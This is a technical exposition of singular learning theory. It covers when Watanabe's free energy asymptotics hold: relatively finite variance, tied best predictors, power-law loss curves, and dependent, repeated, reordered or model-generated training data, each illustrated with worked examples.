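Relatively finite variance is the requirement that E(f²) ≤ c·K(w). Watanabe (2010) stated a closely related condition earlier, in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*. There, a problem is called renormalizable if, near the best distribution p₀ in the model, K(w) is at least a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p₀ to p(x|w). This means that a change of weights that alters the predictions must raise the expected loss at least in proportion to that divergence.

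For regression, the two conditions nearly coincide. Suppose the network predicts g(x, w) and the noise has variance 1. Let g₀ be the best prediction the network can make, D = g − g₀, and r the part of the target that g₀ misses. Then

K = ½E(D²) − E(D·r),

E(f²) = E(D²) + E((½D² − D·r)²).

If D and r are bounded, E(f²) is at least E(D²) and at most a constant times E(D²). The divergence from p₀ is ½E(D²). So both conditions mean that K is at least a constant times E(D²).

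For a realizable target, r is zero and K equals ½E(D²). The result extends beyond regression, since a lemma by Urdshals and colleagues implies that E(f²) ≤ 2e^M·K for any realizable target if f never exceeds a positive number M. The condition also holds for a regular model, because D grows at most in proportion to the distance from the single optimum, while K grows like the square of that distance.

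The condition E(f²) ≤ cK can also hold for a target that is neither realizable nor regular. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the a²b² model with the wrong noise level. The model predicts ab with variance 2, and the data are pure noise with variance 1. No choice of a and b corrects the variance, but K = a²b²/4 and E(f²) = K + K², so the condition holds on the unit square with c = 5/4. λ and m are still 1/2 and 2.

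The condition fails when E(D·r) cancels ½E(D²), so that the network can change its predictions while staying almost equally far from the target. This could not happen if the functions a network can compute formed a convex set, because E(D·r) would never be positive, but for most networks these functions do not form a convex set.

### Two equally good means

Let the model be a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w, with a uniform prior on w over [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2]. Let the data be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The parameter set is compact and defined by the inequalities w² ≥ 1 and w² ≤ 4, and f is a polynomial in w, so only the condition on the target is in doubt.

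The excess loss is K = (w² − 1)/2, so the means −1 and 1 are equally good. Near each of them K grows linearly, because both optima lie on the boundary, and λ = m = 1. The two means give different predictions, and the log ratio between them is 2x, which has mean 0 and mean square 4. Relatively finite variance therefore fails, because it would require 4 ≤ c·0 for some finite c.

The same argument rules out every tie between different distributions, because K is zero at both optima while E(f²) is zero at only one. *From Global to Local* (2025) therefore requires the best distribution to be unique in its definition of relatively finite variance.

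We can calculate the free energy directly. Let S be the sum of the n observations. Then

nL_n(1) = A − S and nL_n(−1) = A + S,

where A is a random quantity with mean nL(w0). Each interval contributes its likelihood at the optimum times a factor of about 1/(2n), so

F_n ≈ A − log(e^S + e^(−S)) + log n + log 2.

When S is far from zero, the first logarithm is very nearly |S|. S is normal with variance n, so the mean of |S| is √(2n/π), and

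E(F_n) ≈ nL(w0) − √(2n/π) + log n + log 2.

At n = 10,000 the new term is −80, while log n is 9.2.

The new term arises because chance makes one of the two means fit the sample better, and the posterior concentrates on that one. Watanabe's formula contains nL_n(w0), whose value depends on the choice of w0 when the optimal parameters give different distributions. If w0 is the mean that fits this sample better, F_n still exceeds nL_n(w0) by about log n. If w0 is fixed in advance, the formula's error is of order √n.

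Differencing E(F_n) gives the expected loss on new data, which is below L(w0) by about 1/√(2πn). At n = 10,000 that is 0.004, forty times λ/n. The averaged prediction can achieve a lower loss than any single w because, when S is close to zero, the posterior is split between the two means, and a mixture of the two normal distributions fits the data better than either one. At S = 0 the gain is 0.37, but S falls between −1 and 1 in only 0.8% of samples of this size. In a typical sample the posterior is almost entirely on one side, and the excess loss is about 1/n, as in the ordinary theory.

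### A neuron with two best fits

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive the general formula for finitely many tied distributions. They assume that relatively finite variance holds around each one separately, and find

E(F_n) = nL(w0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here μ is the expected maximum of a set of correlated normal variables, one for each tied distribution. With two distributions, μ = √(V/2π), where V is the variance of the log ratio between them. In the example above V is 4, which gives √(2n/π) again. λ̂ is an average of the learning coefficients at the optima, weighted by how often each optimum fits the sample best. In Watanabe's theorem, the smallest coefficient determines the result instead.

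If the expected loss on new data has an asymptotic expansion, it is L(w0) − μ/(2√n) to leading order. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the gain of μ/(2√n) to the posterior concentrating on the optimum that best fits the sample. In the two-means example, the gain comes instead from samples for which the posterior puts substantial weight on both means. Concentrating on one mean cannot produce the gain, because both means predict new data equally well.

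Their example is a single sigmoid neuron, σ(ax + b), with inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2. The target rises from 0 to 1, stays there, and falls back to 0. A single neuron can only rise or only fall, so it can follow just one of the two slopes. The best fits are (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and its mirror image (−5.13, 7.71). Each fit is regular on its own, with λ = 1.

They simulated at least 10,000 datasets at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 600. The gap between the average free energy and their formula stayed about the same size as n grew, as a bounded remainder should. By a rough calculation μ is about 1.8 here, so at n = 600 the new term is about −43 and log n is 6.4. (The prior printed in the paper allows only positive a, which would exclude one of the two optima. This is presumably a misprint.)

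### A single best prediction is not always enough

Suppose the model is a normal distribution in the plane whose mean moves along a curve, and the target's mean is at the origin. If the curve is a circle around the origin, every point on it is tied. Watanabe chose a curve that only just departs from the circle, with mean

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

The prediction's squared distance from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so a = 0 is the only optimum and K = a⁴/2. But the prediction moves in proportion to a, so E(f²) is about a². K/E(f²) therefore goes to zero as a approaches 0.

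With n observations, the posterior depends mainly on

nK_n ≈ na⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal variable. The noise pushes a out to a distance of order n^(−1/6), much farther than it would in a regular model. This lowers the expected free energy by about 0.49·n^(1/3), or 11 at n = 10,000. Watanabe finds that the expected loss then differs from L(w0) by an amount of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n.

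This example is a borderline case. If the squared distance is changed to 1 + κa² + a⁴, the model is regular for positive κ and has two tied optima, one on each side of a = 0, for small negative κ. Only κ = 0 gives a unique optimum at which the condition fails. The ties occur over a range of κ because the curve is symmetric.

### Which optimum the posterior chooses

Jin's paper studies how a person learns from data that several explanations fit equally well, and it shows why ties matter for interpreting λ. Its main theorem is that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest local learning coefficient. The theorem assumes renormalizability and a single best-fitting distribution, so it does not cover the two-means example.

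A supplement allows finitely many tied distributions. Jin proves that the posterior then never settles on one. As data accumulate, it repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to full concentration on each of them. The learning coefficient λ still affects which parameters the posterior favors among those that give the same distribution, but it does not determine which distribution the posterior favors. This is because the log odds between two tied distributions follow a random walk with mean-zero steps, which reaches a size of order √n, while a difference in λ contributes only a multiple of log n.

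In the two-means example, the log odds are 2S, which has an average absolute value of 160 at n = 10,000. A difference of 1 in λ would shift them by only 9.2. Differences in λ could be much greater for large networks, and the shift from a difference of 100 would exceed the typical effect of chance until n reached about 700,000.

The local learning coefficient at a tied optimum keeps its usual meaning, since a small enough ball around that optimum excludes the others. Shrinking the ball does not help with Watanabe's curve, because the condition fails arbitrarily close to a = 0.

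### Do large networks have tied predictors?

An exact tie between two solutions is more likely to come from symmetry than from coincidence, because a slight change in the data would break a coincidental tie. Suppose a dataset contains every labelled image and its mirror image equally often. Reflecting the first-layer weights of a fully connected network gives a second network that makes the same prediction for each image as the original makes for its mirror image, so both have the same expected loss. If the best network's predictions are not mirror-symmetric, its reflection is a different solution with the same loss.

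Near-ties can also produce the effect at moderate n. If the target's mean in the two-means example is 0.01 instead of 0, the mean 1 is better than −1 by 0.02 per observation. The total advantage exceeds the noise in the log odds only when n is above about 10,000.

Size works against large ties, at least for networks with a linear output layer and squared-error loss. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are tied predictors of the same width. With noise variance 1, their average has an expected loss lower by E((g₁ − g₂)²)/8. A network of twice the width can compute this average by running the two networks side by side. So if doubling the width improves the best possible loss by δ, the tied predictors satisfy

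E((g₁ − g₂)²) ≤ 8δ.

When the network can represent the target almost exactly, V is close to E((g₁ − g₂)²), so μ is at most about 1.1√δ. For δ = 0.0001 and n = 1,000,000, a two-way tie then lowers the expected free energy by at most about 11, which is less than the amount that increasing λ by 1 would add.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated an exact tie between best predictors in a large network. Nagayasu and Watanabe's neuron has only two parameters. Separately trained networks often reach similar losses while making different errors, which shows that training finds many comparable solutions but not that any of them is the best the architecture allows.

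### Power-law loss curves

A language model's loss typically falls as a small inverse power of the amount of training data, n, which is much slower than 1/n. The realizable theory predicts an excess loss of λ/n, so it seems not to apply.

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) derives such a curve, in which one part of the loss falls like n^(−α/(1+α)), where α describes how quickly the patterns in the data weaken. The exponent comes from a count similar to Vaintrob's for Hermite polynomials. If the k-th pattern has a strength proportional to k^(−1−α), n examples are enough to detect roughly n^(1/(1+α)) patterns, and each detected pattern adds an error of about 1/n. With α = 1/2, a hundred times as much data reduces this part of the loss by a factor of 4.6 instead of 100.

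A target with patterns at every scale may be one that no finite network can represent exactly. But this is not what makes the decline slow, since the same count applies to an infinitely large model that can represent every pattern. For a network of fixed size, the loss would eventually flatten out at L(w0), and if relatively finite variance holds, the gap between the loss and L(w0) would follow λ/n in the last part of the decline.

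These curves also don't indicate that relatively finite variance fails. In both examples above where it fails, the expected loss approaches L(w0) from below, so it rises with n at large n, whereas measured loss curves fall.

Singular learning theory can even produce a similar power law before the limit. Suppose the network has a series of solutions in which a learning coefficient of λ leaves an excess loss of about λ^(−α). The posterior favors the solution that minimizes

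nλ^(−α) + λ log n,

which has a λ of order (n/log n)^(1/(1+α)). Its excess loss falls like n^(−α/(1+α)), apart from a logarithmic factor, until the network runs out of better solutions. This calculation applies the asymptotic formula to each solution when there are only just enough data to favor it, and Vaintrob doubts that the formula is accurate at such sample sizes.

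## Dependent, repeated and reordered training data

Watanabe assumes that every training example comes independently from one distribution q. Real training sets contain duplicate pages, many passages from the same book, and sources mixed in hand-chosen proportions. The first half of the proof still holds for such data, because λ and m depend only on K and the prior. However, the distribution that K averages over and the size of the sampling noise can change.

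Many of the examples below use a simple regular model, a normal distribution with unknown mean w, variance 1 and a flat prior. The true mean is 0. The model has λ = 1/2, so the i.i.d. theory predicts an error of 1/(2n).

### Exchangeable data

Data are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, which means one can generate it by drawing a distribution q at random and then drawing every point independently from q.

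Watanabe uses this theorem to argue that a Bayesian who adopts a model and a prior cannot consistently deny that an unknown q exists. The model and prior together define an exchangeable joint probability for the data, so by the theorem some random q must exist. The chosen model and prior are only one special case of how q could arise.

Once q has been drawn, the theorems apply with the λ and m for that q, so λ and m can be random. For the model that predicts ab, suppose the true mean is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Then m is 2 if the mean is 0 and 1 if it is 0.5.

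The argument is about the learner's assumptions, and it doesn't make the data exchangeable. For example, the words of a sentence have an order even if a model doesn't use it.

De Finetti's theorem also needs an infinite sequence. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows why this matters with a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to N. The shuffled sequence is exchangeable and never contains a repeat, whereas N independent draws from any distribution on these numbers are all different with probability at most N!/N^N, which is 0.6% for N = 7. Shuffling a training set therefore makes it exchangeable, but it can still be far from i.i.d.

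For a learner, the consequences are milder than this example suggests. If the examples were i.i.d. before shuffling, they are still i.i.d. afterwards. If we treat a corpus of N examples as fixed and train on n of them, drawn without replacement, the variance of any average is about 1 − n/N times its i.i.d. value. This reduction is negligible when the learner trains on 1% of the corpus. When it trains on the whole corpus, there is no sampling noise, but K then measures the loss on that corpus and not on new data.

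### Fixed inputs with independent outputs

In a designed experiment, someone chooses the inputs and only the outputs are random. This affects two standard methods for estimating generalization error from training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation leaves out each example in turn and scores the prediction for it. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the posterior variance of each example's log-probability, averaged over the examples.

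For i.i.d. data, leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC are asymptotically equivalent. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved this for singular models and tested it on a network with three tanh units whose target needed only one. Over 100 datasets of 200 examples, the true error averaged 0.0264, the cross-validation estimate 0.0298 and WAIC 0.0278. The proof relies on independence, which makes the expected leave-one-out loss with n examples equal to the expected loss on new data with n − 1.

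Watanabe finds that when the inputs are fixed, WAIC still estimates the error at those same inputs, while leave-one-out cross-validation does not. The difference grows if the inputs have many dimensions or if one input strongly influences the fit.

A linear model shows the effect. Let the prediction be wx, with noise variance 1 and a flat prior. The leverage of an input is its share of the total squared input, h = x²/Σx_i². The expected excess loss at that input is ½ log(1 + h), but the leave-one-out estimate averages −½ log(1 − h). If 99 inputs equal 1 and one equals 30, the last has a leverage of 0.90. Averaged over the 100 inputs, the expected excess loss is 0.0037, while WAIC gives 0.0039 and leave-one-out gives 0.0121.

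The leave-one-out estimate is three times too high because it tests the prediction at input 30 using only examples at input 1, while every dataset in this experiment includes the input 30. The true error is also below λ/n, which is 0.005 here, and agrees with it only when every leverage is small.

### Different training and test distributions

The posterior depends only on the training data, so a change in the test distribution affects the error but not λ or the free energy. In his review, Watanabe credits Yamazaki and co-authors (2007) with analyzing Bayesian prediction in this case.

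The test error is easy to bound in one mild case. Suppose the target is realizable, only the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing, and no input is more than C times as likely in testing as in training. The excess loss at each input is never negative, so the test error is at most C times the error on the training distribution, or about Cλ/n.

Without such a bound, the rate itself can change. Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and predicts w² at input 0 and w at input 1. The true mean is 0 at both inputs, and the noise variance is 1. If all the training examples have input 0, then K = w⁴/2 and λ = 1/4, so the error at input 0 is 1/(4n). But the posterior spreads over values of w up to about n^(−1/4), so the error at input 1 falls only like 1/√n. At n = 10,000 the two errors are 0.000025 and about 0.002.

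### Curricula and changing mixtures

The distribution can also change during training, as when a curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones. The order of the examples does not affect the posterior, which is proportional to the prior times one factor for each example. It does affect gradient descent, because later steps can undo earlier ones.

Suppose the examples are independent but come from several sources, whose shares of the data settle at π_1, …, π_S. The average loss then settles at

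L(w) = π_1 L_1(w) + ⋯ + π_S L_S(w),

where L_s is the expected loss on source s. The excess loss K, the optimal set and λ therefore all belong to the average distribution, and not to whichever source came last.

Suppose the first 90% of the examples have mean 0 and the last 10% have mean 1. The best single mean is 0.1, and the posterior concentrates there. As n grows, its excess loss on the last stage alone tends to ½ · 0.9² = 0.405. Under gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.01, each example from the last stage reduces the estimate's expected distance from 1 by 1%, so after 1,000 of them the estimate is close to 1 and the first stage has almost no effect on it. Reversing the stages would not change the posterior, but gradient descent would end near 0.

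There is no such floor if one parameter setting fits every source exactly. Each source's excess loss is then non-negative, so a source with share π has an excess loss at most 1/π times the average. The learning coefficient of the mixture is also at least as large as that of any single source, because parameters that do well on average must do well on each source. For example, if K is a² on one source and b² on another, each source alone has λ = 1/2, and their mixture has λ = 1.

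All of this requires each source's share of the data to converge. If two sources alternate in stages that double in length, each source's share keeps swinging between one third and two thirds. The best parameter then keeps changing, and no single K describes the data.

### Repeated examples

Training for several epochs shows the learner each example more than once. If each of m distinct examples appears r times, the likelihood is the ordinary likelihood of the m examples, raised to the power r, so the posterior is the one for those m examples at inverse temperature r.

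Watanabe gives the error of such a posterior. For fixed r and large m, it is

(1/m) · ((λ − ν)/r + ν),

where ν, the singular fluctuation, is r/2 times the limit of the expected total posterior variance of the log-probabilities. At r = 1 the two ν terms cancel, leaving λ/m. For a regular model with a realizable target, λ and ν both equal d/2, so the error is d/(2m) for every r.

In the normal model with m = 100 and r = 10, the posterior is centered on the average of the 100 distinct examples. This average has variance 1/100, and the error is about 0.005. Using λ/n with n = 1,000 would give 0.0005, a tenth of the actual error. Cross-validation is even less accurate. When it omits one copy of an example, the other nine remain in the training set, so its estimate of the excess loss averages about −0.004, which would mean that the learner predicts better than the true mean.

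In singular models, repetition can also change the error. For the network with three tanh units, Watanabe estimated λ at about 5.6 and ν at about 7.9. By the formula, the numerator of the error then rises with r at a rate of ν − λ = 2.3 near r = 1, so a slightly sharper posterior predicts less well. As r grows, the method approaches maximum likelihood, which Watanabe considers a poor method for singular models.

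Uneven repetition does more damage. Suppose that 90 examples appear once and 10 appear 91 times each, which again makes 1,000 in total. The normal model's estimate is a weighted average, and its variance is that of an average of only

(Σr_i)² / Σr_i² ≈ 12

examples, where r_i is the number of copies of example i. The error is 0.041, eight times as large as when every example appears ten times. Removing the extra copies would bring it back to 0.005 with a tenth of the data.

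### Dependence over time

In a Markov model, each symbol depends on the one before it, and in a hidden Markov model, an unseen state follows such a chain. Both are designed for dependent data, and *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (2017) lists both among the models whose λ is known. But λ is defined for a particular K, and K depends on what counts as one data point.

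If the data are n separate sequences of fixed length, each sequence is one data point. Watanabe's theorem applies unchanged if the sequences are i.i.d., even if the symbols within each one depend strongly on each other. But the value of λ can depend on the length. For example, suppose a chain with states A and B always starts in A, and the probabilities of leaving A and of leaving B are unknown. Sequences with one transition give information only about the probability of leaving A, so λ = 1/2. With two or more transitions, λ = 1.

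If the data are instead a single growing sequence, K must be a long-run average. This usually requires ergodicity, meaning that averages over time converge to the same limit whatever the starting point. If the chain moves from A to B and never returns, extending the sequence after that move adds no information about the probability of leaving A.

Dependence also causes problems when the model leaves it out. Suppose each observation is ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise, with the noise scaled so that the variance of the observations stays 1, and the learner treats the observations as independent draws with mean w. The variance of the average of n observations is τ/n, where τ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The table gives expected excess losses for large n, in units of 1/n.

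| ρ | Unrelated new observation | Next observation in the sequence | WAIC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −8.5 |

The error on the next observation is still λ/n, because that observation shares some of its noise with the earlier data. This agrees with the identity, which holds for any sequence, that the next loss is F_(n+1) − F_n. The error on an unrelated observation is τλ/n. WAIC estimates neither error when ρ is positive, because its penalty accounts only for independent noise.

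Watanabe writes that evaluation methods for general dependent data, such as time series, are "not yet fully constructed". He mentions leave-future-out cross-validation, which predicts later observations from earlier ones. If it scores the next observation, it estimates the third column of the table. Estimating the second column would require a gap between the earlier observations and the scored one.

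The Jensen's inequality bound on the expected free energy, which Nagayasu and Watanabe used for ReLU networks, holds however the training examples depend on one another, as long as each example on its own has distribution q. Its derivation moves an expectation inside a logarithm and never multiplies probabilities of different examples, so it doesn't need independence. If V follows the usual power law, Watanabe's formula is therefore still an upper bound on the expected free energy, up to a constant.

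The opposite inequality can fail. In the normal model, sampling noise lowers the expected free energy by 1/2 if the data are independent and by τ/2 if they are dependent. For fixed τ, the difference is constant in n, so it doesn't affect the log n term. But if all n observations are copies of one draw, the reduction is n/2, which grows much faster than log n.

A full theorem would need a new version of step four in Watanabe's proof, with a central limit theorem for the whole random function ξ_n that allows dependent examples. Dividing the log ratio by the square root of K is done one example at a time, so dependence does not affect it. If the dependence fades fast enough for this central limit theorem to hold, the formula for F_n follows with the same λ and m, and only the bounded term differs.

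*Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning* (2024) supplies tools of this kind. It bounds the sampling error over a whole class of functions for β-mixing data, where β_k measures the dependence between the data so far and the data k steps later. Setting every β_k to zero recovers the standard i.i.d. bound. The paper is not about singular models, and it notes that the mixing coefficients are often unknown in practice. Troiani and Murfet's September 2026 restatement of the free energy theorem still assumes i.i.d. data.

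### Counting tokens or contexts

Urdshals and colleagues note that extensions of the theory to Markov processes usually assume ergodicity, which natural language probably violates. They instead count each full context of 2,048 tokens as one data point, which is reasonable when the training software feeds in chunks of text independently. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) similarly uses n i.i.d. pairs, each consisting of a context and the text that continues it.

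Measuring the data in tokens or in contexts gives the same λ. The excess loss per context is 2,048 times the average excess loss per token, and multiplying K by a constant changes neither λ nor m. In the free energy, log n is larger by a constant, log 2,048 or about 7.6, when n counts tokens instead of contexts. An error of λ/n per context, where n is the number of contexts, equals an error per token of λ divided by the number of tokens.

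The estimator's recommended temperature, β = 1/log n, depends only a little on whether n counts contexts or tokens. With a million contexts, it multiplies the loss per token by about 150 million if n counts contexts and by 96 million if n counts tokens. Urdshals and colleagues instead set the multiplier to 30, so the choice of unit matters little in their estimates.

Dependence within a document matters more, and its effect depends on how good the model is. Suppose some parameter setting gives the correct probability of each token given the tokens before it. Then the log ratio for each token, minus its mean given the earlier text, averages zero whatever that text was. These differences are uncorrelated across tokens, so dependence between tokens does not increase the variance of the noise. The average of K over the contexts that actually occur must still converge.

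A model that misses some of the dependence has correlated errors. Suppose it overlooks a document's topic, and as a result the noise terms of any two of its 2,048 tokens have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of their sum is then

1 + 2,047 · 0.01 ≈ 21

times what it would be for independent tokens. In the normal model, the error on a token from a new document is also 21 times λ divided by the number of tokens.

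If n counts contexts, the theorem gives an error of λ/n per context even with these correlations. But this error is for a learner that keeps updating its posterior as it reads the new context, because averaging the probability of a whole context over the posterior is equivalent to such updating. A language model in use keeps its weights fixed, so the factor of 21 is more relevant to it.

Contexts need not be independent either. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 49 contexts. Shuffling these contexts among millions of others makes their dependence harder to see but doesn't remove it, as in Vovk's example.

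Urdshals and colleagues add that their theory does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most capability tests involve long answers to particular prompts, whose distribution probably isn't stationary. They think the learning coefficient may be unaffected to leading order, but leave the question open.

### Data that depend on the model

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy produces the data, so the data distribution changes as the agent learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to this setting. Each data point is a trajectory, the record of one episode. The loss is the regret G(w), which is the best possible expected return minus the expected return of policy w.

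A trajectory collected under an old policy w_i is not a fair sample for another policy w. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the trajectory's regret by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under w_i. The unknown dynamics of the environment cancel in this ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's actions. The average of the weighted regrets over n trajectories, G_n(w), is an unbiased estimate of G(w), and the generalized posterior is proportional to exp(−nG_n(w)) times the prior.

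The main theorem is that, near an optimal policy, the free energy of this posterior grows like nG_n(w0) + λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient of the regret. The trajectories are independent but not identically distributed, so the proof replaces the usual central limit theorem with Lyapunov's, which allows the distributions to differ.

The theorem also assumes that no trajectory does better than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds, for example, in a deterministic environment when the model contains an optimal policy. The assumption serves the same purpose as realizability. It means regret is never negative, so if regret averages zero under the best policy, it must be zero on every trajectory that policy can produce, and the noise vanishes at the optimum. In an environment with random transitions, a lucky trajectory can beat the best expected return and violate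 the assumption. At local minima that are not global, relatively finite variance has to be checked separately.

The remaining gap is that the theorem takes the behavior policies w_1, …, w_n as given, but in training each w_i depends on earlier trajectories, so the trajectories are not independent. Each corrected term still has mean G(w) given all the earlier trajectories. A central limit theorem for sums of this kind could probably replace Lyapunov's if the variances stabilize and the probability ratios stay moderate. The second condition is hard to meet, because if two policies differ by a factor of 1.1 in the probability of each action, the ratio can reach almost 14,000 after 100 actions.

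The theory's predictions were tested on a network trained to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was more often in the top-left corner than anywhere else. The network first learned to move up or left at random, then to head reliably for the corner, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimated local learning coefficient rose. The estimate averaged 28.4 in the first phase over 25 runs. It declined slowly during the last phase, although the policy hardly changed.

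These results fit the prediction that learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They don't test the theorem's treatment of noise, because the estimator measures the shape of the regret function, which doesn't depend on how the trajectories were collected.

A learner can also train on text or images that it generated. If a Bayesian learner repeatedly samples from its averaged prediction and updates on each sample, the samples are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, they then behave like i.i.d. draws from the model at a single parameter w*, which is drawn at random from the posterior given the real data.

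In the normal model with m real examples, the posterior mean has variance 1/m around the truth, and w* has a further variance of 1/m around the posterior mean. Training on unlimited synthetic data therefore raises the error from 1/(2m) to 1/m. If the learner instead generates all the data from its posterior mean, without updating the generator, the error stays at 1/(2m).

The free energy theorem still applies to the synthetic data, but with w* as the target. In the model that predicts ab with a true mean of 0, a random draw from the posterior almost never has ab exactly 0. The synthetic data therefore have m = 1, even though the real data had m = 2.
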